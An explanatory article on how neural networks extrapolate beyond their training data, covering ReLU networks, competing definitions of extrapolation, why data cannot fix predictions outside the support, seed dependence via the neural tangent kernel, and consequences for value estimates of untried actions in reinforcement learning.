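# How neural networks extrapolate to unseen inputs, and why their value estimates there are hard to predict

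## Background: fitting a function, unseen inputs and value estimates

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes until the function reproduces a set of examples. The trained network accepts any input of the right format, so it also returns an answer for inputs that resemble none of the examples. Predicting at such inputs is called extrapolation. The answer depends on the examples, but also on the random numbers from which training started, the network's internal layout (its architecture) and the procedure that adjusted the parameters. This matters in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving rewards, because an agent often chooses between actions by estimating how good each one would be, and it may never have tried some of them.

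### Regression and a small network

Regression uses example pairs to predict a number y from an input x. The simplest form fits a straight line, y = a + bx. *Shallow Neural Network*, a physics lecture by Münchmeyer and Shiu (2024), gives the example of the Hubble–Lemaître law, in which the speed at which a galaxy recedes is proportional to its distance. The values of a and b are usually chosen to minimize the squared loss, which is the sum, over all examples, of the squared difference between the predicted and recorded y.

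A straight line cannot follow a curve, but a network can. The smallest useful example in the lecture, which comes from Simon Prince's textbook *Understanding Deep Learning*, has one input, one output and ten parameters:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁·ReLU(θ₁₀ + θ₁₁x) + φ₂·ReLU(θ₂₀ + θ₂₁x) + φ₃·ReLU(θ₃₀ + θ₃₁x)

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs zero for a negative number and leaves a positive number unchanged. The formula contains three of these, called hidden units, which together form the network's one hidden layer. If θ₁₀ = −2 and θ₁₁ = 1, the first unit computes x − 2 and clips the result to zero wherever x is below 2, so its graph is flat up to x = 2 and then rises with slope 1. The factor φ₁ stretches this bent line or turns it upside down, and φ₀ moves the whole sum up or down. Adding the three bent lines gives a continuous graph with up to four straight pieces and three kinks. The slope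 of each piece depends only on the units that are active there, meaning not clipped. For example, where units 1 and 3 are active and unit 2 is not, the slope is θ₁₁φ₁ + θ₃₁φ₃.

A network of this type with D hidden units has at most D kinks and D + 1 pieces. More units allow shorter pieces and a closer fit. By the universal approximation theorem, a wide enough network can match any continuous function as closely as one likes on a bounded range of inputs. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the parameters that achieve this, or that the network will match the function outside that range.

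Training usually works by gradient descent. The computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. For example, the model f(x) = θx has one parameter, θ. If θ starts at 0 and the only training example is x = 1, y = 2, the loss is (0 − 2)² = 4 and its slope with respect to θ is 2(0 − 2) = −4. With a step size of 0.1, θ moves to 0.4. The slope there is −3.2, so the next step takes θ to 0.72. The steps keep shrinking as θ approaches 2.

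Gradient descent starts a network from random weights and offsets, called the initialisation, because hidden units that started with identical values would receive identical adjustments and stay identical. A number called the seed fixes the random draw, so two runs with different seeds start from different functions. Sahs and colleagues (2020), in *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, described these initial functions for networks with one input and one hidden layer. A hidden unit with input weight w and offset b has its kink at x = −b/w. If both numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, the kinks are concentrated near x = 0 and become rare further out. The initial function also tends to be rather flat. Sahs and colleagues measure its roughness by adding up the squares of the slope changes at the kinks. Under Glorot initialisation, a common recipe, the expected roughness for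 H hidden units is 4H/(H + 1)², or about 0.04 for a hundred units. Under He initialisation, it is 4 whatever the width. Training then adjusts the initial function to fit the examples, but many functions fit the same examples, so the result can depend on the starting point.

### What counts as extrapolation

The examples come from some source, the training distribution, and the set of inputs that the source can produce is its support. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, build their definition on this. Let g be the true function, f the trained network, D the support and X the larger set of inputs on which someone wants predictions. Choose a distribution P over the inputs that lie in X but not in D, and a loss ℓ that measures the gap between two numbers. The extrapolation error is then the average loss over P:

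extrapolation error = E over x drawn from P of ℓ( f(x), g(x) )

At a single input, the extrapolation error is the difference between the network's prediction and the true value. The average error also depends on P, the distribution of test inputs, which the experimenter chooses. The same network can have very different average errors on inputs just beyond the training data and on inputs a hundred times further out.

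Not every new input calls for extrapolation in this sense. Suppose a source produces only numbers between −2 and −1 and between 1 and 2. If no training example sits at 1.5, a prediction there fills a gap between training points, but the source could have produced 1.5. A held-out test set checks this ordinary case. The inputs 5 and 0 both lie outside the support, even though 0 has examples on both sides.

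An older, more geometric usage calls a prediction interpolation if the input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, and extrapolation if it lies outside. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) defines the convex hull of a set of points as the smallest convex set that contains them all. For points on a line, it is the stretch from the lowest to the highest, and for points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band pulled around them. A prediction at the input 0 in the example above would then count as interpolation.

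Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that the convex hull is of little use for the data on which people actually train networks. They start from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi (1988) about N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that another point drawn the same way lies inside the hull of the first N tends to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. For d = 100 that threshold is about 11 trillion points, and a small photograph has thousands of dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) also concludes that the number of examples must grow exponentially with d for other families of distributions.

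Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues checked how many test images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (large photographs) fell inside the hull of the training images. As they included more pixels, the share dropped towards zero, well before they had included them all. They also tested whether a trained network rearranges the images so that new ones land between old ones. To do this, they passed the images through a network trained on ImageNet, which represents each image as 512 numbers. When they used only 10 of those numbers, 90% to 95% of test images lay inside the hull, but with 30 the share was 14% for MNIST, 1% for ImageNet and zero for CIFAR.

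Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepting the geometry but disputing the conclusion. A point on a curved wire lies between its neighbours along the wire, but outside the straight segment that joins them. Bonnasse-Gahot therefore compressed the last hidden layer of several image classifiers and found that 8 numbers, or even 4, could replace the original 128 while preserving accuracy. In that compressed space, the great majority of test images fell inside the hull. Even so, hull membership was a poor guide to accuracy, and closeness to training examples was a better guide.

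The two sides differ over which space to measure in, but they agree that whether an input lies inside the hull reveals little about whether the network will get it right. Networks classify new images well even though nearly all of those images lie outside the hull in pixel space. If extrapolation meant prediction outside the hull, the term would cover almost every prediction on high-dimensional data, easy or hard. Balestriero and colleagues themselves call for a better definition. The support works better because a new photograph from the same source stays within it however many pixels the photograph has. However, we can't observe the support directly, only a finite sample from it. A bell curve's support also includes every number on the line, so strictly nothing lies outside it. In practice, regions that the source almost never reaches raise the same difficulties as regions it cannot reach.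 From here on, extrapolation means prediction outside the support or in these rarely reached regions.

### Three meanings of "hard to predict"

Calling a network's answers at unseen inputs "hard to predict" can mean three things. The answers may be unstable, changing between training runs on the same data. They may be unforeseeable, meaning that nobody can work them out from the data and the design without training the network. Or they may be wrong. These problems are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

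A model can make the same prediction in every training run and still be wrong. For example, a straight line fitted to y = x² at x = 0 and x = 1 predicts 3 at x = 3 wherever training starts, but the true value is 9. Neural networks can err in a similarly systematic way. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks continue in nearly straight lines outside their training range, so they miss a quadratic target there.

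With squared loss the link between instability and error is exact. Write f_s(x) for the prediction of the run with seed s, and average over seeds:

average of (f_s(x) − g(x))² = (average prediction − g(x))² + run-to-run variance

Suppose three runs predict 4, 5 and 6 where the truth is 9. Their squared errors are 25, 16 and 9, which average 16.7. The mean prediction is 5, and its squared distance from 9 contributes 16 of that average. The disagreement among the runs contributes the remaining 0.7. Someone who saw only the three predictions could compute the 0.7 but not the 16, which depends on the true value.

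Fixing the seed and every other source of randomness in training makes a network's answer perfectly repeatable, but not necessarily foreseeable, since running the training may still be the only way to find it. However, according to the workshop paper *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions*, the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs tend towards a constant as the inputs move further from the training data, and this constant is often close to the best single answer for the whole training set. For squared loss, that is the average of the training outputs, which anyone can calculate before training starts. Where this pattern holds, one can roughly foresee the network's answer far from the data, but whether that answer is right depends on the true function there.

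### Rewards, values and actions without a record

In reinforcement learning, the fitted function estimates future reward. Murphy (2024) defines the standard terms in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and moves to a new state s′. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. To compare rewards received at different times, the agent multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The return is the discounted total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

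The value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s under a particular policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy these functions carry a star, and Q* satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and E averages over the possible next states. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards.

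Murphy illustrates this with a corridor of three states, 1, 2 and 3, and two actions, up and down. Moving down from state 3 reaches the goal, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Moving up from state 1 also ends the episode, and no move except the one into the goal gives a reward. Let γ be 0.9. From state 2 the goal is two steps away, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The Bellman equation gives the same figure in two stages. In state 3, moving down is worth 1 and moving up is worth 0.81, so the best value there is 1. Moving down from state 2 is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Moving up from state 2 leads to state 1, whose best value is 0.81, so that move is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, and the agent should move down. If γ were 1, both moves from state 2 would be worth 1, because a detour would not reduce the return, and the values would not show which move to choose.

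Once an agent has Q*, it can act well by taking the action with the highest value in each state. This requires comparing all the available actions, so the agent needs a value for each, whether or not it has tried them. In a problem as small as the corridor, it can keep these values in a table. Murphy follows an agent that starts with a table of zeros and updates an entry whenever it tries the corresponding action. After two episodes, the entry for moving up from state 3 was still 0. The correct value is 0.81, but the agent had not yet made that move, and an untried entry keeps its initial value. The standard remedy is exploration, such as choosing a random action a small fraction of the time. With suitably shrinking update steps, the table converges to Q* if the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely.

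Outside toy problems, no agent can meet that condition. A program that plays a video game from the screen image will hardly ever see the same screen twice, so a neural network replaces the table. The network outputs a value for every pair of state and action, and each training step on one pair can also change its output for others. For an action that the agent has never tried in any comparable state, the output is an extrapolation, but the action rule gives it the same weight as an estimate based on a thousand trials. The values of untried actions also affect training, because the maximum in the Bellman equation includes actions that the agent has not tried in the next state.

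Sometimes the agent cannot try an action to see what happens. Murphy mentions clinical trials, where the state is a description of the patient and the action is a treatment. A record of past cases contains only the outcome of the treatment each patient received. A program that learns to recommend treatments from such a record must still estimate the value of the other treatments, because it has to compare them to recommend one.

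## Why the training data alone cannot settle the prediction at an unseen input

Training data does not determine the prediction at an input outside the region it covers, whatever method produces the prediction. For example, a record of past treatments does not determine the value of a treatment that nobody received. Suppose that many functions fit the same finite set of observations, that some of them differ by arbitrarily large amounts outside the observed region, and that no test using only data from that region can distinguish them. Then something other than the data must determine which prediction is made.

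### The argument step by step

Suppose that all the training inputs lie in a window from −π to π, and that a network f fits the recorded outputs well. Now add one more ReLU unit, which outputs zero until x reaches π:

f_r(x) = f(x) + r · ReLU(x − π)

The extra term is zero inside the window, so f_r has the same training error as f for every r. Infinitely many functions therefore fit the data equally well. Noise in the observations allows even more, because functions that only pass close to the points also become acceptable.

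At x = 3π, f and f_r differ by 2πr, which is about 6 for r = 1 and about 6,283 for r = 1,000. Since r can be any number, so can the prediction. The difference can also be large without a kink at π. The smooth term 0.001 · (x/π)⁴⁰ never exceeds 0.001 inside the window, but at 2π it is about 1.1 billion.

Outputs from the window cannot distinguish f from f_r, because both functions make any given set of them equally probable. The two functions also score the same on held-out data from the window, and collecting more data there does not help. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) illustrates this with small ReLU networks fitted to x² between −3 and 3. Extra points improve the position of the kinks inside that range, but the outermost pieces extend beyond it, where no data constrain them. Even unlimited data from the range would not determine the output there. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical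 Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) points out that the distribution of the data fixes the average output only at inputs within the support. Outside it, the average output is "not identified", meaning that different values are compatible with everything one could observe from that source.

A trained network still returns a single number at an unseen input such as 3π. That number depends partly on the architecture, the training procedure, the starting weights and the encoding of the inputs. It can still be correct, and some guesses can be better than others. For example, if the true function is known to be a straight line, two noise-free points determine it everywhere, but that knowledge has to come from outside the data.

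### Candidates that nearly agree

Rival explanations rarely agree exactly on the window. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, therefore work with approximate agreement. They call two functions P₁ and P₂ observationally equivalent within a tolerance ε if their root-mean-square gap over the training distribution is at most ε:

√( E over training inputs x of (P₁(x) − P₂(x))² ) ≤ ε

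Suppose that one of the two generated n observations, each with bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ. Any rule for deciding which one it was will do better under one candidate than under the other. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit for the less favourable case:

probability of a correct decision ≤ Φ( √n · ε / (2σ) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is one half. The proof uses the fact that the best test for choosing between two known functions compares how probable the data are under each. The test's success depends only on the total squared gap between the functions at the observed inputs, relative to the noise. The same limit applies to every rule that uses only data from the window, including cross-validation, which repeatedly hides part of the training data and scores each candidate on the hidden part.

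With 200 observations, a noise level of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.071, the limit is 84%. With 2,000 observations it rises to 99.9%. So if two candidates differ at all on the window, enough data will separate them. If they agree exactly, as f and f_r do, ε is zero and the limit stays at chance, 50%, however many observations there are. The claim that no test can tell the candidates apart is therefore strictly true only when they agree exactly. For near agreement, it holds as long as the noise hides the difference.

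New data from just outside the window can break the tie. Suppose that the gap between the candidates grows by at least r for every unit of distance past the boundary, and that the new inputs are spread evenly over a strip of width δ. The root-mean-square gap over the strip is then at least rδ/√3. It is sure to reach ε once

δ ≥ √3 · ε / r

For a tolerance of 0.071 and a gap that grows at rate 1, the strip must be about 0.12 wide. In a strip at least that wide, the candidates differ at least as much as in the window. Whether a test detects the difference still depends on the noise and on the number of new points. The strip only moves the boundary outwards, and one can always add another ReLU unit with its kink at the new edge.

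### A sine wave or a polynomial

In the main example of *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar and colleagues trained networks of the same design, with five hidden layers of 256 units, on 128 noise-free points of sin x between −π and π. Some networks received x itself as input, and others received the pair (sin x, cos x), known as Fourier features. Both kinds reached an error of about 0.3% on the training range, measured as the average absolute error divided by the average absolute size of the true value. Between π and 3π, the error was 155.9% with x and 0.3% with the Fourier features. Predicting zero everywhere would have given an error of 100%.

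The Fourier features work because they turn extrapolation into a familiar case. The inputs 7 and 0.72 differ by almost exactly 2π, so they yield nearly the same sine and cosine, and a network that has learned the right output for one has learned it for the other. This encoding amounts to an assumption that the true function repeats every 2π. Nothing in the window guarantees that it does. The ninth-degree Taylor polynomial,

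x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

follows the sine so closely between −π and π that the root-mean-square gap is only 0.0016. At 3π the sine is back at zero, while the polynomial is close to 800. Had the polynomial been the true function, the predictions of the networks with Fourier features would have been off by 99.8%. A method that builds its answer from powers of x had the opposite record. Fitted to data from the polynomial, it was exact outside the window, but fitted to data from the sine, it missed by more than 9,999%.

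The comparison favors the Fourier features because one of the network's two inputs is already the answer. A further experiment, with two periodic inputs, is more realistic because it tests a slightly wrong frequency. Outside the training range, the root-mean-square error was 0.008 with the correct frequency, 0.258 with a frequency 10% too low, and 0.554 without any periodic features. On the training range, however, the wrong frequency had a lower error than the correct one, 0.004 against 0.008, so anyone choosing by fit to the training data would have picked the worse assumption.

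Aguilar and colleagues also tested whether data from beyond the boundary help. They drew 200 slightly noisy points of the sine between −π and 0 and had a selection rule choose among four models: Fourier features, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and a straight line. Cross-validation chose the Fourier features in 244 of 300 trials and a polynomial in the other 56. A strip of new data as wide as the window led to the right choice every time. The formula gives a minimum width of about 0.017 here, but a strip of 0.02 led to the right choice in only 57% to 69% of trials, depending on the number of points. To beat cross-validation, the strip had to be about 0.16 wide, which is only one-twentieth of the window's width, and contain at least 25 points. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how much data one needs in practice.

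The encoding matters for images too. The same researchers trained a network to recognise tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals and tested it on a fourth, which stained its slides differently. The network ranked a random tumour image above a random normal one 99.8% of the time on new slides from the three training hospitals, but only 75% of the time on slides from the fourth. The latter figure rose to 98% after the researchers converted all images to a common stain, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light. This conversion encodes the assumption that the stain is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

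### A power law or an exponential

The functions x² and 4^(x−1) both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2. At x = 1.5, they equal 2.25 and 2, but at x = 10, they equal 100 and 262,144. Aguilar and colleagues drew 150 noisy points between 1 and 2 from each function and fitted straight lines to transformed data. A power law is a straight line on a plot of log y against log x, and an exponential is a straight line on a plot of log y against x.

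| True function | Straight line fitted to | Error from 1 to 2 | Error from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | log y against log x | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| x² | log y against x | 3.2% | over 9,999% |
| 4^(x−1) | log y against log x | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| 4^(x−1) | log y against x | 1.1% | 12.8% |

All four lines fit the data inside the window to within a few per cent, but a wrong choice ruins the prediction outside it. The correct choice also fits somewhat better inside the window, so the data give some evidence for it. With 150 points and this much noise, the upper bound on the probability of choosing correctly is practically 100%. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their bound restricts nothing in this example or in the noise-free sine example. The two examples show how large an error a wrong assumption can cause. The impossibility of choosing from the data depends on pairs of candidates that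 match exactly inside the window, or differ too little to detect through the noise. Someone also had to narrow the choice to two candidates first, which the data in the window cannot do.

A neural network given log x and log y, which turn the power law into a straight line, still missed by 83% outside the training window because it did not continue the line. The assumption needed to extrapolate therefore includes the type of model as well as the encoding.

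The orbits of real planets gave a similar result. Under Kepler's third law, a planet's orbital period is a power law in its distance from the star and the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues trained on 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance and tested on 481 planets further out. A network given the raw quantities had an error of 6.9% on the inner planets and 79% on the outer ones. A linear fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.8% on the outer planets and estimated the exponent of distance as 1.493, close to the theoretical 1.5. Here physics provides a reason to trust the power law far from the data. Pfister and Bühlmann contrast such cases with predicting a drug's effect on infants from a trial in adults, where nobody fully understands the mechanism.

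### Whether simplicity or smoothness breaks the tie

Preferring the simplest function that fits the data does not settle the prediction, because simplicity depends on the vocabulary used to describe the functions. If sine counts as a basic function, sin x takes one term and the Taylor polynomial takes five, but sin x takes infinitely many terms if only powers of x are allowed. Both have short descriptions as differential equations, since the sine satisfies y″ = −y and the polynomial's tenth derivative is zero. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the general problem in 1954. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) summarise it by saying that past observations always contain several patterns, and continuing them leads to incompatible predictions.

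A preference for simplicity can still be a good bet. Rowan (2026), in *From inverse problems to neural operators*, takes it as an empirical fact that the equations governing physical systems have few terms and a simple form. Rowan concedes that simplicity is hard to define and uses the working rule that an expression is not simple if it nests nonlinear functions inside one another. The evidence for this preference is the success of simple equations elsewhere in physics, which again comes from outside the training data. The preference also gives no guarantee, since *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) notes that any class of hypotheses does badly in some situations.

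The sine and the polynomial are both smooth, so assuming smoothness alone does not decide between them. Pfister and Bühlmann propose a stricter, numerical assumption, that the slope outside the support stays within the range of slopes found inside it. For the sine, slopes in the window run from −1 to 1. Starting from zero at π, the function can then move by at most 2π on the way to 3π, so its value there lies between about −6.3 and 6.3. This rules out the polynomial's value of nearly 800, but leaves a range six times as wide as the sine's own range. If the polynomial were the true function, the assumption would be false, and data from the window would hardly show this.

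In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) measure how much an assumption about the function leaves undetermined outside the support of the training data. Their measure is the largest possible disagreement between two functions that satisfy the assumption and agree on the support. This disagreement is zero for straight lines. If the slope is at most L in either direction, the disagreement is 2Lδ at a distance δ from the support, because one function can rise by Lδ while the other falls by Lδ. If the functions only have to keep rising or keep falling, the disagreement is infinite.

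*Engression* contains an apparent counterexample, in which the training data reveal the function outside the training range. Suppose that noise disturbs the input before the function acts on it, so that the output recorded at x = 2 is the function's value at 2.3. Observations near the edge of the range then carry information about the function beyond it. Shen and Meinshausen prove that, if this noise is unbounded and the function always rises or always falls, the full distribution of outputs within the training range determines the distribution at every input outside it. If the noise instead affects the output, functions that fit the training data equally well can again disagree without limit outside the range. The extra knowledge comes from the assumption that the noise enters before the function acts.

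### How this differs from the no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems, the best-known results on the limits of learning from data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with someone who predicts each morning whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any prediction rule is right every day in one of them, wrong once in three of them, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every day in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average, which is no better than guessing.

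The weak point is the equal weighting, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald say amounts to assuming a world where past days carry no information about future ones, so that learning is impossible. They defend the more modest conclusion that no rule using only data succeeds in every situation where some other rule would. Every such rule has an inductive bias, a built-in preference among the functions that fit. In their view, many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model chosen by the user, and can be justified only relative to that model.

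The argument about unseen inputs needs only two candidate functions, without equal weighting or a large family of possibilities. Aguilar and colleagues point out that the two obstacles also have opposite remedies. Assuming smoothness overcomes the no-free-lunch theorems, because it links each unseen input to its neighbours, but it does not rule out either the sine or the polynomial. Data from beyond the boundary can separate the sine from the polynomial, but they do not help a learner when every input is independent of every other. A restriction strict enough to exclude one of the candidates would also settle the matter, but choosing it requires already knowing which candidate to exclude.

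### Whether pretraining supplies the missing assumption

Developers first train many current models on a wide range of other data. This stage, called pretraining, could teach a model which continuations are common in the world. Aguilar and colleagues tested two pretrained models on the sine example without changing their weights: TabPFN, which predicts missing entries in tables, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series. Given x itself, TabPFN had an error of 226% between π and 3π, worse than the network trained from scratch. With the Fourier features, its error fell to 0.1%. TimesFM had an error of 8.9% without the features and 1.0% with them.

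The result for TimesFM suggests that pretraining supplied the assumption that a wave-like series will keep repeating. But TimesFM also continued the wave when the data came from the Taylor polynomial. Its forecast was within 9.5% of the sine and 99.8% away from the polynomial, which was the true function. Pretraining had replaced the user's assumption with one drawn from other data, and this helped only when the new case resembled that data. On the power law, even with the correct logarithms, TimesFM was off by 28% and TabPFN by 85%. The logarithms of the new inputs still lay outside the training range, and TabPFN's predictions stayed within the range of the training outputs.

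Pretraining data also cover only some of the possible cases. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) examines networks trained on examples drawn from a known prior, a probability distribution over possible cases. In one experiment, the prior allowed only the values 0 and 1. The networks all predicted well at those two values, but each behaved differently between them.

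## Networks that agree on the training points and differ elsewhere

The training data do not fully determine a network's prediction at an unseen input. The prediction also depends on other factors, including the network's initial weights. The effect of these weights is easiest to see in a model small enough to train by hand.

### A worked example with two parameters

Suppose the model f(x) = ax + bx² is trained on a single example, x = 1 and y = 1. At x = 1 the model predicts a + b, so the squared loss is (a + b − 1)², and every pair with a + b = 1 fits perfectly. The loss has the same slope with respect to a and b, 2(a + b − 1), because x and x² are equal at x = 1. Each step of gradient descent therefore changes a and b by the same amount, leaving a − b unchanged.

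Training starts from a = 0 and b = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The prediction at x = 1 is 0, both slopes are −2, and the first step moves both parameters to 0.2. The prediction is now 0.4 and both slopes are −1.2, so the second step moves both parameters to 0.32. Each step cuts the error to 60% of its previous size, and both parameters approach 0.5.

If training starts from a = 1 and b = −1 instead, the prediction at x = 1 is again 0, so the steps are the same size as before. The parameters move to 1.2 and −0.8, then to 1.32 and −0.68, and approach 1.5 and −0.5. Starting from a = −1 and b = 1 likewise leads to −0.5 and 1.5.

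| Start (a, b) | Trained function | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5x + 0.5x² | 1 | 3 | 55 |
| (1, −1) | 1.5x − 0.5x² | 1 | 1 | −35 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.5x + 1.5x² | 1 | 5 | 145 |

At x = 2, for example, the second function gives 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. All three runs have zero training error, but their predictions at x = 10 differ by as much as 180.

These differences existed before training. The second run began with the function x − x², which is −2 at x = 2 and −90 at x = 10, and its trained predictions at those points are lower than the first run's by exactly 2 and 90. Training added the same function, 0.5x + 0.5x², in all three runs. The three initial functions were all zero at x = 1, so the training example gave no information about how they differed elsewhere.

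A second example at x = 2 would determine both a and b and remove the disagreement. But neural networks often have many more parameters than training examples, so some combinations of parameters keep their initial values, as a − b did.

### Hidden units that training never reaches

Some hidden units in a ReLU network can keep their initial weights and offset throughout training. A hidden unit contributes v · ReLU(wx + b) to the output, where w is its input weight, b its offset and v its outgoing weight. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) lists how the output changes with each of these numbers. A small increase in v changes the output in proportion to ReLU(wx + b), while a small increase in w or b changes it only if the unit is active at x. If a unit is inactive at every training input, none of these changes affects the output at those inputs, so gradient descent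 never adjusts v, w or b.

Suppose that all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and that one hidden unit computes ReLU(x − 2). The unit outputs zero at every training input, so training does not change its weights or bias, and its kink stays at x = 2. Suppose two networks differ only in this unit's outgoing weight, which is +0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other. They make the same predictions on the training data at every step, so training changes the rest of both networks in the same way. At x = 4, the unit outputs 2, which adds 1 to one prediction and subtracts 1 from the other, so the predictions differ by 2. At x = 10, they differ by 8.

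Random initialisation thus produces terms like r · ReLU(x − π), with a random r. If w and b are drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero, one hidden unit in eight is inactive between 0 and 1 and switches on somewhere to the right. A wider network has more of these units, but their effect doesn't average away. Each unit contributes less under the usual scaling, in which the variance of each outgoing weight is 1 divided by the number of units. If w and b have a standard deviation of 1, the total slope these units add far to the right has a standard deviation of about 0.21 at any width.

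A unit that faces the other way, such as ReLU(2 − x), is active on all the data, so training adjusts it. The examples therefore affect how sharply the network bends at x = 2, even though none of them lies near that point and the unit's graph is a straight line between 0 and 1.

### A formula for wide networks

For very wide networks, one can calculate the whole trained function from the initial function and the training data. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the central quantity in this calculation in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), and Lee, Xiao and colleagues derived its implications for the weights and predictions in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019).

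Let ∇f(x) be the list of slopes of the prediction at x, one for each parameter. If the parameters change slightly, the prediction at x changes by the sum of each slope times the change in its parameter. Now take a gradient step of size η on a training input xᵢ where the error, prediction minus target, is eᵢ. With half the squared error as the loss, the step changes the parameters by −η · eᵢ · ∇f(xᵢ). The prediction at any other input x therefore changes by

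−η · eᵢ · K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how far a training step at one input moves the prediction at another.

In an ordinary network, K changes as the parameters change, but in a very wide one each parameter needs to move only a little to fit the data, so K hardly changes. Lee and colleagues checked this by training ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in K was roughly inversely proportional to the width. In the infinite-width limit, K does not change at all and is the same for every seed.

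If K stays fixed, all the steps taken at xᵢ add up to some multiple cᵢ of K(x, xᵢ), so the trained function is the initial function f₀ plus a weighted sum of kernels:

f(x) = f₀(x) + c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ)

The weights follow from the requirement that the trained function fits every example. Write X for the list of training inputs, y for the list of targets and K(X, X) for the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. Solving the n equations for the n weights gives

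f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · (y − f₀(X))

The trained function equals the initial function plus a correction. At each input, the correction is a weighted sum of the initial errors at the training inputs, and the kernel determines the weights.

The two-parameter model provides a check. It is linear in a and b, so its kernel never changes and the formula is exact. The slopes of the prediction are x and x², so K(x, 1) = x + x² and K(1, 1) = 2. The formula becomes

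f(x) = f₀(x) + ½(x + x²) · (1 − f₀(1))

All three initial functions are zero at x = 1, so the correction at x = 2 is ½ × 6 = 3. Adding the initial values 0, −2 and 2 gives 3, 1 and 5, as before. If training stops early, the formula still holds with a smaller correction. After k steps of size 0.1, the correction in the example is 1 − 0.6ᵏ of its final size. This is 64% after two steps, which matches the parameter's value of 0.32 out of a final 0.5.

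### How much the predictions vary between runs

The formula shows where the seed enters. Let q(x) stand for K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹, the list of weights that the prediction at x gives to the training targets. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, split the trained function into two parts:

f(x) = q(x) · y + [ f₀(x) − q(x) · f₀(X) ]

For an infinitely wide network, q(x) · y is the same in every run, and only the bracket depends on the seed. The bracket is the part of the initial function at x that cannot be reconstructed with the same kernel from the initial function's values at the training inputs.

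Before training, the outputs of a very wide network at any set of inputs follow a joint bell curve centred on zero, because each output is the sum of many small random contributions. The bracket therefore averages to zero over seeds, and the average trained network predicts q(x) · y. Let C(x, x′) be the average of f₀(x) · f₀(x′) over seeds. The run-to-run variance is then

variance at x = C(x, x) − 2 q(x) · C(X, x) + q(x) · C(X, X) · q(x)ᵀ

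At a training input xᵢ, q(xᵢ) gives weight 1 to that input's own target and 0 to all the others. The bracket becomes f₀(xᵢ) − f₀(xᵢ) = 0, so the variance is zero and the trained network outputs the target regardless of its initial value there. At other inputs, the output usually still depends partly on the initial function.

If we draw the initial a and b in the two-parameter model independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the bracket equals ½(a − b)(x − x²), and its variance is ½(x − x²)².

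| x | Average prediction | Standard deviation over starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.18 |
| 1 (training input) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 55 | 63.6 |

The variance is also zero at x = 0, where there is no training example, because ax + bx² is zero there for every a and b. If the true value at 0 were 7, every run would predict 0 and be off by 7. The targets y do not appear in the variance formula, so replacing the example (1, 1) with (1, 100) would change every average prediction in the table except the one at 0 but leave the standard deviations unchanged. In this limit, the disagreement between runs depends on the training inputs and the network's design, but not on whether the average prediction is right, which matters for anyone who uses disagreement to measure doubt.

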